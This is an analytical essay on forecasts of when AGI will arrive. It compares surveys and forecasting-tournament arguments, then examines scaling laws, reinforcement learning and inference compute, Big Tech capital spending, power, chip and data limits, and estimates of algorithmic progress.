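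None of the interviewed researchers who worked on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, expected AGI within 50 years. Nine months after the interviews, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a product of that branch. This doesn't prove the researchers wrong, because the group was small and ChatGPT was not AGI. But people who know a technology's current faults best may base their predictions mainly on those faults.

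### The tournament's probabilities and arguments

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put more effort into drawing out arguments than any of the surveys did. It had four stages of discussion and gave prizes for good rationales. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to check forecasts, so for distant events they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

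One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, which avoided the need to define AGI. The table gives the median probabilities from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023).

| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters (27–32 people) | All experts (12–15 people) | AI experts only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
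| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

The experts considered AGI by 2050 more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did. The groups differed less on the question about a single system with four named abilities. The superforecasters' median date for that was 2060, and the experts' was 2046.

The same people gave much lower probabilities in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, which offered no rewards for accuracy. The median superforecaster put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, and the median expert at 25%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound economic transformation. Bostrom might well affirm AGI before AI met this demanding definition, so the two sets of answers don't strictly contradict each other. But in the same survey about 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while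 only about 26% gave it a probability of 50% or more by 2070, which suggests that some of them didn't have a settled view.

Hadshar sorts the teams' arguments and quotes nine teams. The quotes come from several questions, including some about AI catastrophes and future spending on compute. The number of teams quoted for an argument shows how widely it came up, but not how many people believed it.

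The most common argument, recorded by seven of the nine teams, was that AGI will arrive late because more computing power and data won't be enough and it will need new breakthroughs. One said, "The current AI research is a dead end for AGI." Another thought that progress would require a better understanding of human mental processes.

Four teams expected generality to be hard to achieve, arguing that a system may do well at individual tasks and still be unable to combine them, or that meeting several criteria at once is much harder than meeting each one. One of these teams also recorded the counterargument that Gato, a Google DeepMind model, had already shown that one system can handle diverse tasks. Two teams cited a shortage of training data, one because "most human behavior is not yet digitized". Two others warned of unforeseen obstacles. One of them compared AI progress to an S-shaped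 curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens, and noted that an observer on the steep part can't tell where it will flatten.

Five teams distrusted forecasts of early AGI because past predictions about AI, or experts' predictions about their own fields, had been too optimistic. Two said that laws or public resistance might slow AI down. A few arguments appeared only once. One was that hackers, criminals and hostile states would attack AI systems and so delay AGI. Another was that we may live in a simulation whose makers won't let us build AGI.

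The most common argument for an early date was the rapid progress of recent years, which five teams recorded. One team answered that this gives too much weight to a year or two of impressive models and too little to some 75 years of AI research, in which many optimistic predictions failed. Two teams recorded the view that scaling or continued growth in computing power might be enough to reach AGI. Two pointed out that AI had reached milestones sooner than experts predicted. This can be true even though many optimistic predictions failed, because predictions about AGI may have been too early while predictions about narrower tasks were too late.

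Three teams mentioned new kinds of hardware. Two named quantum computers, and one suggested that optical neural networks could suddenly make training cheaper. The teams described these as possible developments that would bring AGI sooner. In the passages Hadshar quotes, no team says that AGI depends on them.

Four teams recorded both recent progress and the need for breakthroughs, so we can't tell from the counts which way each team leaned. As the teams discussed the questions during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question shrank by 42%, but the spread of the AI experts' answers tripled. There were only five AI experts, so one person changing their answer could have had a large effect. The superforecasters may have persuaded each other, but reciprocal scoring also gave them an incentive to move towards the answer they expected others to give.

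### LEAP's question about 2040

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040. Of the questions in this section, this one connects reasons to a date most directly, because it specifies a year and the same people were asked about both kinds of factor. The institute's article on the survey mentions the question but doesn't report the answers, and refers readers to the LEAP website for further questions and the analysis of rationales. Readers therefore can't tell from the article whether panelists now name different obstacles from those the tournament teams recorded in 2022.

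Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of written rationales from the panel's first three surveys, looking for the mechanisms behind forecasts of fast and slow progress. They describe the result as a qualitative overview, so it can be used to identify arguments but not to count how many people hold them. Many of the rationales also concern narrower matters than AGI. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for instance, covers AI's future role and limitations in science and medicine. The 277 experts who answered that survey included 97 researchers from policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry, and economists may well give different reasons from computer scientists.

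Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If the panelists discussed their reasons until they all agreed, they might remove half of the variation and still be left with a wide range of possible outcomes.

### Reasons that recur and reasons that fade

The next table compares the reasons across the four data sets that have figures or a ranking. In the Gates column, "prompt" means Gates mentioned the reason before the interviewee answered.

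| Reason | Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13: share who ticked it | AI Impacts, 2022: median reduction in progress | Gates, 2022 | Tournament, 2022: teams quoted, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More or cheaper computing power | 37.3% | 60% | Prompt | 2 |
| Training data | 35.5% | 50% | – | 2, citing a shortage |
| Funding | – | 35% | Prompt | 2, citing a ceiling on spending |
| More researchers | – | 25% | Prompt | – |
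| Better algorithms | Several options | 50% | Prompt | – |
| A new method or breakthrough | 32.5%, "completely unknown" method | – | Prompt; similar to the main reason given for "never" | 7 |
| Insights into the mind or brain | 47.9%, cognitive science | – | – | 1 |
| Quantum or optical hardware | – | – | Prompt | 3 |
| AGI is impossible | 17.8%, "no method" | – | 21 of 97 said "never" | 1 |
| Recent progress | – | – | Prompt | 5 |
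| Poor record of past forecasts | – | – | – | 5 |

Computing power and the need for a new method come up in nearly every data set. AI Impacts' respondents gave computing hardware the most credit for past progress, while the tournament teams mostly doubted that more of it would be enough. These answers are compatible, because hardware could have contributed the most to past progress even if more of it won't be enough in the future.

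Ideas from the study of the mind and brain seem to have become less popular by 2022. Cognitive science was the most popular option in 2012 and 2013, but only one tournament team recorded a similar argument. The difference in method must explain some of this fall, since ticking a box is easier than thinking of an argument and writing it down. But neural networks had also achieved a great deal in the decade between without much new knowledge of the brain, which would naturally make people less interested in that route.

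The table has no figures from after 2022, so it is harder to say which reasons have faded since then. Some arguments from that year need restating. For example, one tournament team cited the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor for the view that even the best systems were still highly specialised. A single chatbot can now translate, write programs and answer questions about law and medicine, so anyone who makes this argument today has to say what kind of generality is still missing. Doubts about scaling have lasted better and appear again in a later survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society.

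### Frequent reasons and strong reasons

A reason's popularity counts in its favour if many people have separately found evidence for it, but people also repeat what they have read. One tournament team supported an early date by citing Metaculus, a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and AI Impacts' survey. If the next survey's respondents have read the same sources, more people will give the same reason even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

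A reason may be true and well supported but still do little to change a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Its effect should depend on how much more likely we would be to observe the evidence if AGI were near than if it were far away. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance of AGI by 2050, which is odds of 1 to 4, and thinks a few years of impressive progress would be 90% likely if AGI were coming by then and 60% likely if it weren't. The progress is 1.5 times as likely in the first case, so the odds become 1.5 to 4 and the probability rises to only 27%. Starting from the same 20%, a less familiar piece of evidence that is five times as likely if AGI is coming by 2050 would raise the odds to 5 to 4 and the probability to 56%. This evidence should change the forecast far more than the progress does, even if only one respondent mentions it and every respondent mentions the progress.

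Researchers could learn more about how strong respondents find an argument by asking them to judge it directly. AI Impacts did this in 2022 with the claim that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. 7% of respondents thought it "quite likely" that the argument was broadly correct, 26% thought it likely, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 46% considered it unlikely or quite unlikely. Counting how many respondents mention the argument would not have shown this division, because those who reject it may mention it as readily as those who accept it.

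## Expecting AGI from more computing power and investment

The AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2022 gave cheaper computing hardware more credit for past progress than any other input. People who expect AGI soon often argue that more computing power will also bring the rest. Their argument has three premises:

1. More compute reliably buys more capability.
2. Compute will keep growing, because investment will.
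3. Capability bought this way extends to general intellectual work.

The conclusion follows only if all three claims are true. A forecaster who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51% sure that this route leads to AGI.

### What more compute buys

Much of the evidence that compute buys capability comes from scaling laws, equations that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted this equation to the results:

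L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The loss, *L*, measures prediction error. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, averaged over all the tokens. The 1.69 is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.074 + 0.094, or 1.858. Using ten times as many parameters and tokens takes 100 times the compute and lowers the predicted loss to 1.69 + 0.034 + 0.049, or 1.773. This halves the avoidable part of the loss, from 0.168 to 0.083. Halving it again would take roughly another 100 times the compute. These numbers are extrapolations, because both models are bigger than any that Hoffmann and colleagues used for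 the fit.

A loss of 1.858 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 15.6%, and a loss of 1.773 means 17.0%. That is a small improvement for 100 times the compute, but a small drop in error can make a big difference to what a model can do. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish the task 37% of the time. Halving its error rate, to one step in 200, raises that to 61%.

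But the equation doesn't show which abilities improve. Loss can fall because a model reasons better or because it has memorised more surnames. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that scaling laws have predicted capabilities well over a limited range, but that simple versions sometimes break down. They leave open whether exponential growth in compute will produce exponential growth in capability, linear growth, or something in between.

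The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. We would expect this pattern if returns to compute diminish. But nobody knows how many index points separate today's models from AGI, or whether a point represents the same gain in capability across the scale.

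Models without a reasoning stage gained only 6 points a year on the same index. The faster progress since 2024 therefore seems due in large part to a change in how developers use compute.

### Practice on problems and longer answers

Until 2024, scaling mostly meant more pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then began to use compute in two other ways. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers. In inference scaling, the finished model writes out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, so each use takes more compute.

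In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written in November 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning (RL) takes a very large amount of compute to improve a model's abilities. He relies mainly on two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times the inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times the RL compute. The RL slope is about half as steep, so raising the score from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000 times as much. OpenAI's graph for its next model, o3, roughly fits this, as the score rose from 26% to 88% when compute grew by a factor of 10,000.

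Ord then estimates what each route would require to produce a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next. The figures for a whole generation are educated guesses.

| Where the extra compute goes | To raise the AIME score from 20% to 80% | To match one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | – | 100 times |
| Inference | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

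Scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) has so far added little to total training compute, because developers started with so little RL. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thinks that developers could manage one or two more tenfold increases after GPT-5, but that any further increase would require far more total compute. That would leave inference scaling, which gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

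Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) responds to both halves of this argument. On RL, it says that Ord estimated slopes from a few points on graphs whose compute axes had no numbers, and that better methods can make the slope much steeper. In one experiment, at a far smaller scale than o1, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while RL was such a small part of the cost.

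Epoch AI argues that the inference cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, or about fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch AI concedes that the trend may slow, and that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small, cheap models behind some of it.

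If price is the main obstacle to AGI, the reply about inference costs matters a great deal for when AGI arrives. LEAP's definition allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as human labour. If the first capable system cost 500 times as much as human labour, its price would have to fall by a factor of 100, which would take two to three years at Epoch AI's rate. However, falling prices only help once a system can do the work at some price. Ord's larger claim is that developers are losing a way to turn compute into greater intelligence. The objection that the data are thin weakens this claim but does not refute it.

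The continued rise of the capabilities index in 2026 doesn't settle the dispute either. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord expected only a bit of slowdown that year, since reinforcement learning still had room to grow. He also wouldn't have been surprised if models kept completing longer tasks, partly because developers were spending more on inference. A better test would hold the cost of each task fixed and check whether new models still improve as quickly.

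### Training compute and the money behind it

Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the trend continued for five years from Grok 4's release, a run in mid-2030 would use about 3,000 times as much compute. It would also cost about 500 times as much, based on Epoch AI's estimate that training costs rise by a factor of 3.5 each year.

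Most of the money for data centres comes from Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. Their capital expenditure (capex) is what they spend on long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. After their first-quarter results in 2026, the four planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). By the end of October, they planned to spend $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). The table's figures for free cash flow, the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capex, come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*.

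| Company | 2026 capex, as planned in January | 2026 capex, as planned in October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

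Revenue is growing quickly too. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that in the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and that of Microsoft's Azure rose by 48%. Amazon's cloud revenue rose by 39%. AI developers' revenue is growing even faster. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. By the end of July it had passed $65 billion, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026), but that is less than a tenth of what the four big companies plan to spend in 2026.

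Until recently the companies could pay for the expansion from their own earnings. According to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, their capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 rose 93% from a year earlier to $496.7 billion, while their cash from operations rose 24% to $498 billion. Because the two are now almost equal, capital spending can't grow faster than operating cash unless the companies draw on their reserves, borrow or sell shares.

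### How far spending can rise

If capital spending kept growing by 77% a year from $725 billion, it would reach about $1.3 trillion in 2027, $2.3 trillion in 2028, $4 trillion in 2029 and $7.1 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI equates $1 trillion with about 3% of US GDP, so $7.1 trillion would be more than a fifth of the present American economy. All private investment in the United States, including houses and factories, is currently a slightly smaller share than that.

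The next table compares slower rates. The last column multiplies the growth in spending by 1.49, Epoch AI's estimate of the factor by which chips' performance per dollar has improved each year since 2023. The calculation assumes that this improvement continues and that chips remain a constant share of spending.

| Growth in capex each year | Capex in 2030 | As a share of 2026 US GDP | Growth in computing power bought each year |
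|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $7.1 trillion | 22% | 2.6 times |
| 40% | $2.8 trillion | 8% | 2.1 times |
| 20% | $1.5 trillion | 5% | 1.8 times |
| None | $0.7 trillion | 2% | 1.5 times |

The first row is close to what has happened. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Training compute has grown faster, at about 5 times a year. Developers have made up much of the difference by running each training job for longer and using a larger share of the world's chips, but both have limits.

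Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. On that trend, they would last a full year by around 2029 (90% interval 2026 to 2036), according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Epoch AI thinks runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the two companies start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically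 speeds up economic growth.

The assumption that compute will keep growing looks sound for the next few years, but the present growth rate does not look sustainable through the 2030s, and something else could interrupt growth sooner.

### Electricity

In a 2024 Epoch AI study, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues found that electricity was the tightest of several physical constraints. They estimated that available power would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, with a wide margin of error. If training runs grew fivefold a year from the size of Grok 4's, they would reach that limit in early 2029, so power would start to slow the trend in 2029 or a little sooner.

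The two main replies are that developers don't need all the power in one place and that they can build data centres quickly. Developers spread the training runs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 over several sites. Epoch AI finds that a data centre drawing a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. In its November 2026 update, Epoch AI still expects the main trends to continue through 2030.

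Local opposition may become a bigger problem than generating capacity. Many American communities object to the strain that data centres put on electricity grids and water supplies. After the midterm elections of November 2026, the investment analyst Dan Ives estimated that 10% of planned data centres might not be built, according to Asianet Newsable's *Dan Ives Sees Cash Flow Rebound In MSFT, META, GOOGL, AMZN*. If purchases of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, losing a tenth of them delays the trend by only about six weeks. Opposition would have to stop far more projects to change the date of AGI much.

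### Chips and memory

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that chip manufacturing would limit computing to about 9 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, a higher limit than the one from electricity. If computing grew fivefold each year, it would reach this limit in early 2030, about a year after reaching the electricity limit.

Supply is already tight. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering computing capacity, and its chief financial officer said that demand still exceeded supply. The price of renting a graphics processor, the usual kind of AI chip, rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* reports that Meta attributed an earlier increase in its spending forecast to higher component prices, at a time when chip and memory costs were rising. When equipment prices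 rise, capex grows faster than compute because part of the increase goes to paying more for the same equipment.

The usual reply is that high prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, which is reasonable, although new factories take years. So far the shortages have raised costs and delayed deliveries, but they haven't stopped the rapid growth in the computing power of the chips sold. Rising memory prices are evidence of a shortage now, but they aren't enough to predict when memory supply would become a lasting limit.

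### Human-written text

Developers can buy more chips, but the supply of public human-written text is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that developers would be training on nearly all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. Under the scaling law above, if the data stay at 10 trillion tokens, even an infinite number of parameters can't bring the loss below 1.69 + 0.094, or 1.784. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold would bring it down to 1.773.

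Genewein and colleagues reply that models may get past the shortage relatively smoothly by learning from data they generate as they act in simulations and the real world. Reinforcement learning already works this way. A model that attempts a million programming problems produces a million new examples, and a program can grade them all.

But this reply raises the dispute about RL again. Ord says that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as predicting text does. If he is right, developers can make up for the shortage of text only by using far more compute for each thing the model learns, so they will reach the limits on money and power sooner. The reply is also most convincing for subjects in which a program can check the answer.

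### Investor patience

Investors could slow the trend well before any physical shortage does. Alphabet lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its third-quarter results, and the four big companies together lost nearly $900 billion. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one of the giant data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה* reports that only 30% had expected this a month earlier. CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* reports that a record 38% thought companies were investing too much.

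This puts the possible date at about May 2027. But fund managers often misjudge such things, and one company trimming its plans would not end the industry's growth. Bank of America itself estimates that capital spending by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash available for it, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

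More optimistic observers point to customers' spending plans. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a survey of 180 technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. None planned to cut their AI budget over the next year, and 73% expected to raise it. The survey ran between May and July, before share prices fell in the autumn.

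Other optimists expect the companies' finances to recover. In *استمرار التشاؤم تجاه أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي غير مبرر*, a column translated into Arabic, Grace Peters gives J.P. Morgan Private Bank's forecast that the companies' combined free cash flow will reach its lowest point in 2027 and turn positive in 2028. Ives expects a similar recovery. Both expect it partly because capex will grow more slowly, and Ives expects its growth rate to peak in 2027. Slower capex growth is good for shareholders, but it undermines the premise behind the early AGI dates, which is that investment will keep compute growing at the present rate.

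### From scored problems to general work

Even if compute keeps growing and raising benchmark scores, it won't lead to AGI unless models also get better at most intellectual work. Pre-training gives some reason to expect such broad improvement, because the training text covers nearly every field. A model that gets better at predicting medical papers, contracts and computer code has probably learned something about medicine, law and programming.

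Reinforcement learning (RL) gives less reason to expect AGI from more computing power. It works best when a program can score the result, as in mathematics and programming, but the results of many jobs can't be scored this way. Nobody can check within seconds whether a company chose the right strategy or whether a historian asked an interesting question. Epoch AI observes that since o1 and o3, much of the effort in RL has gone into extending it beyond mathematics and coding. This is weak evidence that training on mathematics doesn't automatically improve everything else. It is weak because even if the training partly transferred to other fields, developers would still have plenty to gain from training on each field directly.

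Measures of progress have the same bias. Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to mark, so scores could keep rising while other abilities improve more slowly. Revenue is a useful check because customers pay for work they want done, and it supports the argument up to a point. Epoch AI finds that demand in 2026 has grown explosively for coding and for agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, but coding is one of the fields where results are easiest to check.

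The gains may still spread. Genewein and colleagues think that work today's AI can do will very likely become cheap and widely available, even if the frontier stops advancing, but that many intellectual tasks may still need people, depending on how far the frontier moves. Respondents who think current methods lack something essential, such as continual learning, reject this premise of the argument, so they can accept all the figures about chips and money and still expect AGI to take a long time.

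### If growth slows around 2030

Some forecasters who take this argument seriously put much of their probability of AGI before about 2030 and expect the chance in each later year to be lower. They tie the chance of AGI in a given year to how much compute grows that year, and they expect that growth to slow.

Suppose a forecaster believes that AGI needs more training compute than developers use at the end of 2026, but has no idea how much more. She spreads her probability evenly over the next ten orders of magnitude, so each gets 10%. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it rises by 0.7 orders of magnitude annually. AGI then has a 7% chance of arriving in each year, or 28% by the end of 2030. If spending stops growing after that and only the improvement in chips remains, compute grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude, which adds 1.7 percentage points annually.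 The following decade would add 17 points, compared with 28 in the previous four years.

Her 50% date is 2043. If 2030 passes without AGI, she has to rule out the amounts of compute that developers have already tried, and her 50% date moves to 2051, even though she made no mistake in her original forecast. Anyone who reasons this way should expect to move their date later if AGI doesn't arrive during the period of fast growth.

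The example exaggerates how abruptly things would change. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to stop suddenly in 2029, even if the leading developers' compute is growing more slowly by then. If spending stayed constant, the world's stock of chips would still grow for years, and researchers would still find better algorithms. Compute growth might not slow at all if AI had by then become useful enough to speed up the economy or its own development.

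The median LEAP expert seems either not to reason this way or to doubt one of the premises. LEAP's answers imply a chance of only about 20% by 2039, which is lower than the example forecaster's chance for 2030.

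## Expecting AGI from better algorithms and from AI doing AI research

A slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay AGI less if developers kept finding ways to get more out of each operation. Forecasters use *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If physical compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows by a factor of 15. If physical compute then stops growing but efficiency keeps tripling each year, effective compute also triples each year.

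Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run. If effective compute grew by a factor of 15 a year, developers would get there in about two and a half years. If hardware stopped growing and algorithms kept improving by a factor of 3 a year, they would need a little over six. If spending stopped growing but chips also kept improving, by a factor of 1.49 a year, they would need about four and a half. Better algorithms could therefore considerably soften a slowdown around 2030, but how much depends on the factor of 3, which is very uncertain.

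Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute by multiplying yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for better algorithms. They round the product down to 10 and call it conservative. At that rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 billion in ten years.

### How researchers measure efficiency

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to rebuild newer models and see how much compute they need to match an old one. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and found that the compute required had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that such results depend on the level of performance the researchers choose. An old method can reach an easy level with a little more compute, so the improvement looks small, but it might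 need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes the improvement look enormous.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training. It is based on the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, modified so that each parameter and each token counts for more every year. If both become worth 1.7 times as much in a year, efficiency almost triples, because training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens.

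Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to cover everything that raises benchmark scores. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

C = k × log F + b

Here *k* is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and *b* is the quality of its algorithms. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, had enough data, and their average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

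Because this estimate involves dividing by *k*, small differences in *k* change it a lot. If *b* rises by 0.3 a year, a *k* of 0.20 (roughly the value for Llama 2) implies a yearly factor of 4.5, and a *k* of 0.12 (roughly the value for Llama 3.1) implies 12. Across the three families, the estimates ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest headline figure. It measures how quickly later developers catch up with a level of performance already reached. For each level, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. A weighted average of the lines shows the compute needed falling by a factor of about 60 a year, and the median gives a factor of 16. After considering other evidence,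 the author estimates a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

| Source | What the estimate measures | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training compute for a given performance, 2012–2023 | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability score, among the most capable models | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Ho and colleagues | The same, among the models with the best algorithms for their time | 9 (3 to 40) |
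| MIRI | Least training compute with which anyone has matched a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |

Matching an existing model is easier than being first to reach its level, partly because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation), and the compute used to train the larger model isn't counted. Individual models can also distort the trend lines. Grok 3 was the first model in MIRI's data to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, a difference too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic added that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute because they use more each time they are run. The critic still agreed that a factor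 of 3 is too low for catching up.

For the date of AGI, the relevant rate of algorithmic progress is the one at the frontier, since nobody can catch up with a system that doesn't exist yet. MIRI's figures are more relevant to how quickly other developers could build AGI after the first one had. At the frontier, a factor between 3 and 10 each year seems more reasonable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that required compute falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more, but reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

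*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of algorithmic progress, all between about 3x and 4x a year. One is for the compute needed for training, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the falling price of using models. These may not measure the same thing, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the progress comes from better training data, which would make "algorithmic" a misleading name. Future gains would then depend on further improvements in data as well as new ideas.

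### Gains that appear only at large scale

Multiplying hardware growth by efficiency growth assumes that better methods would help just as much if hardware stopped growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption by trying to identify the individual improvements behind the estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most features reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Even after adding improvements from other studies, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

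Gundlach and colleagues then compared the LSTM, a standard network for language before 2017, with its replacement, the transformer, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated these results to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated a 352-fold advantage for an early transformer. A better balance between parameters and data, which also matters more in large models, contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the other changes contributed about 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1 times a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms.

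In the most extreme case, more efficient algorithms would be useless without more hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an equation in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Making the algorithms ten times better leaves capability at 10,000, but increasing both tenfold raises it to a million. Real progress is surely less rigid. Still, if part of the yearly threefold gain came from growing hardware, the earlier estimate of six years without hardware growth is too short. Researchers with too little compute might also overlook a promising method because it would look unimpressive in a small test.

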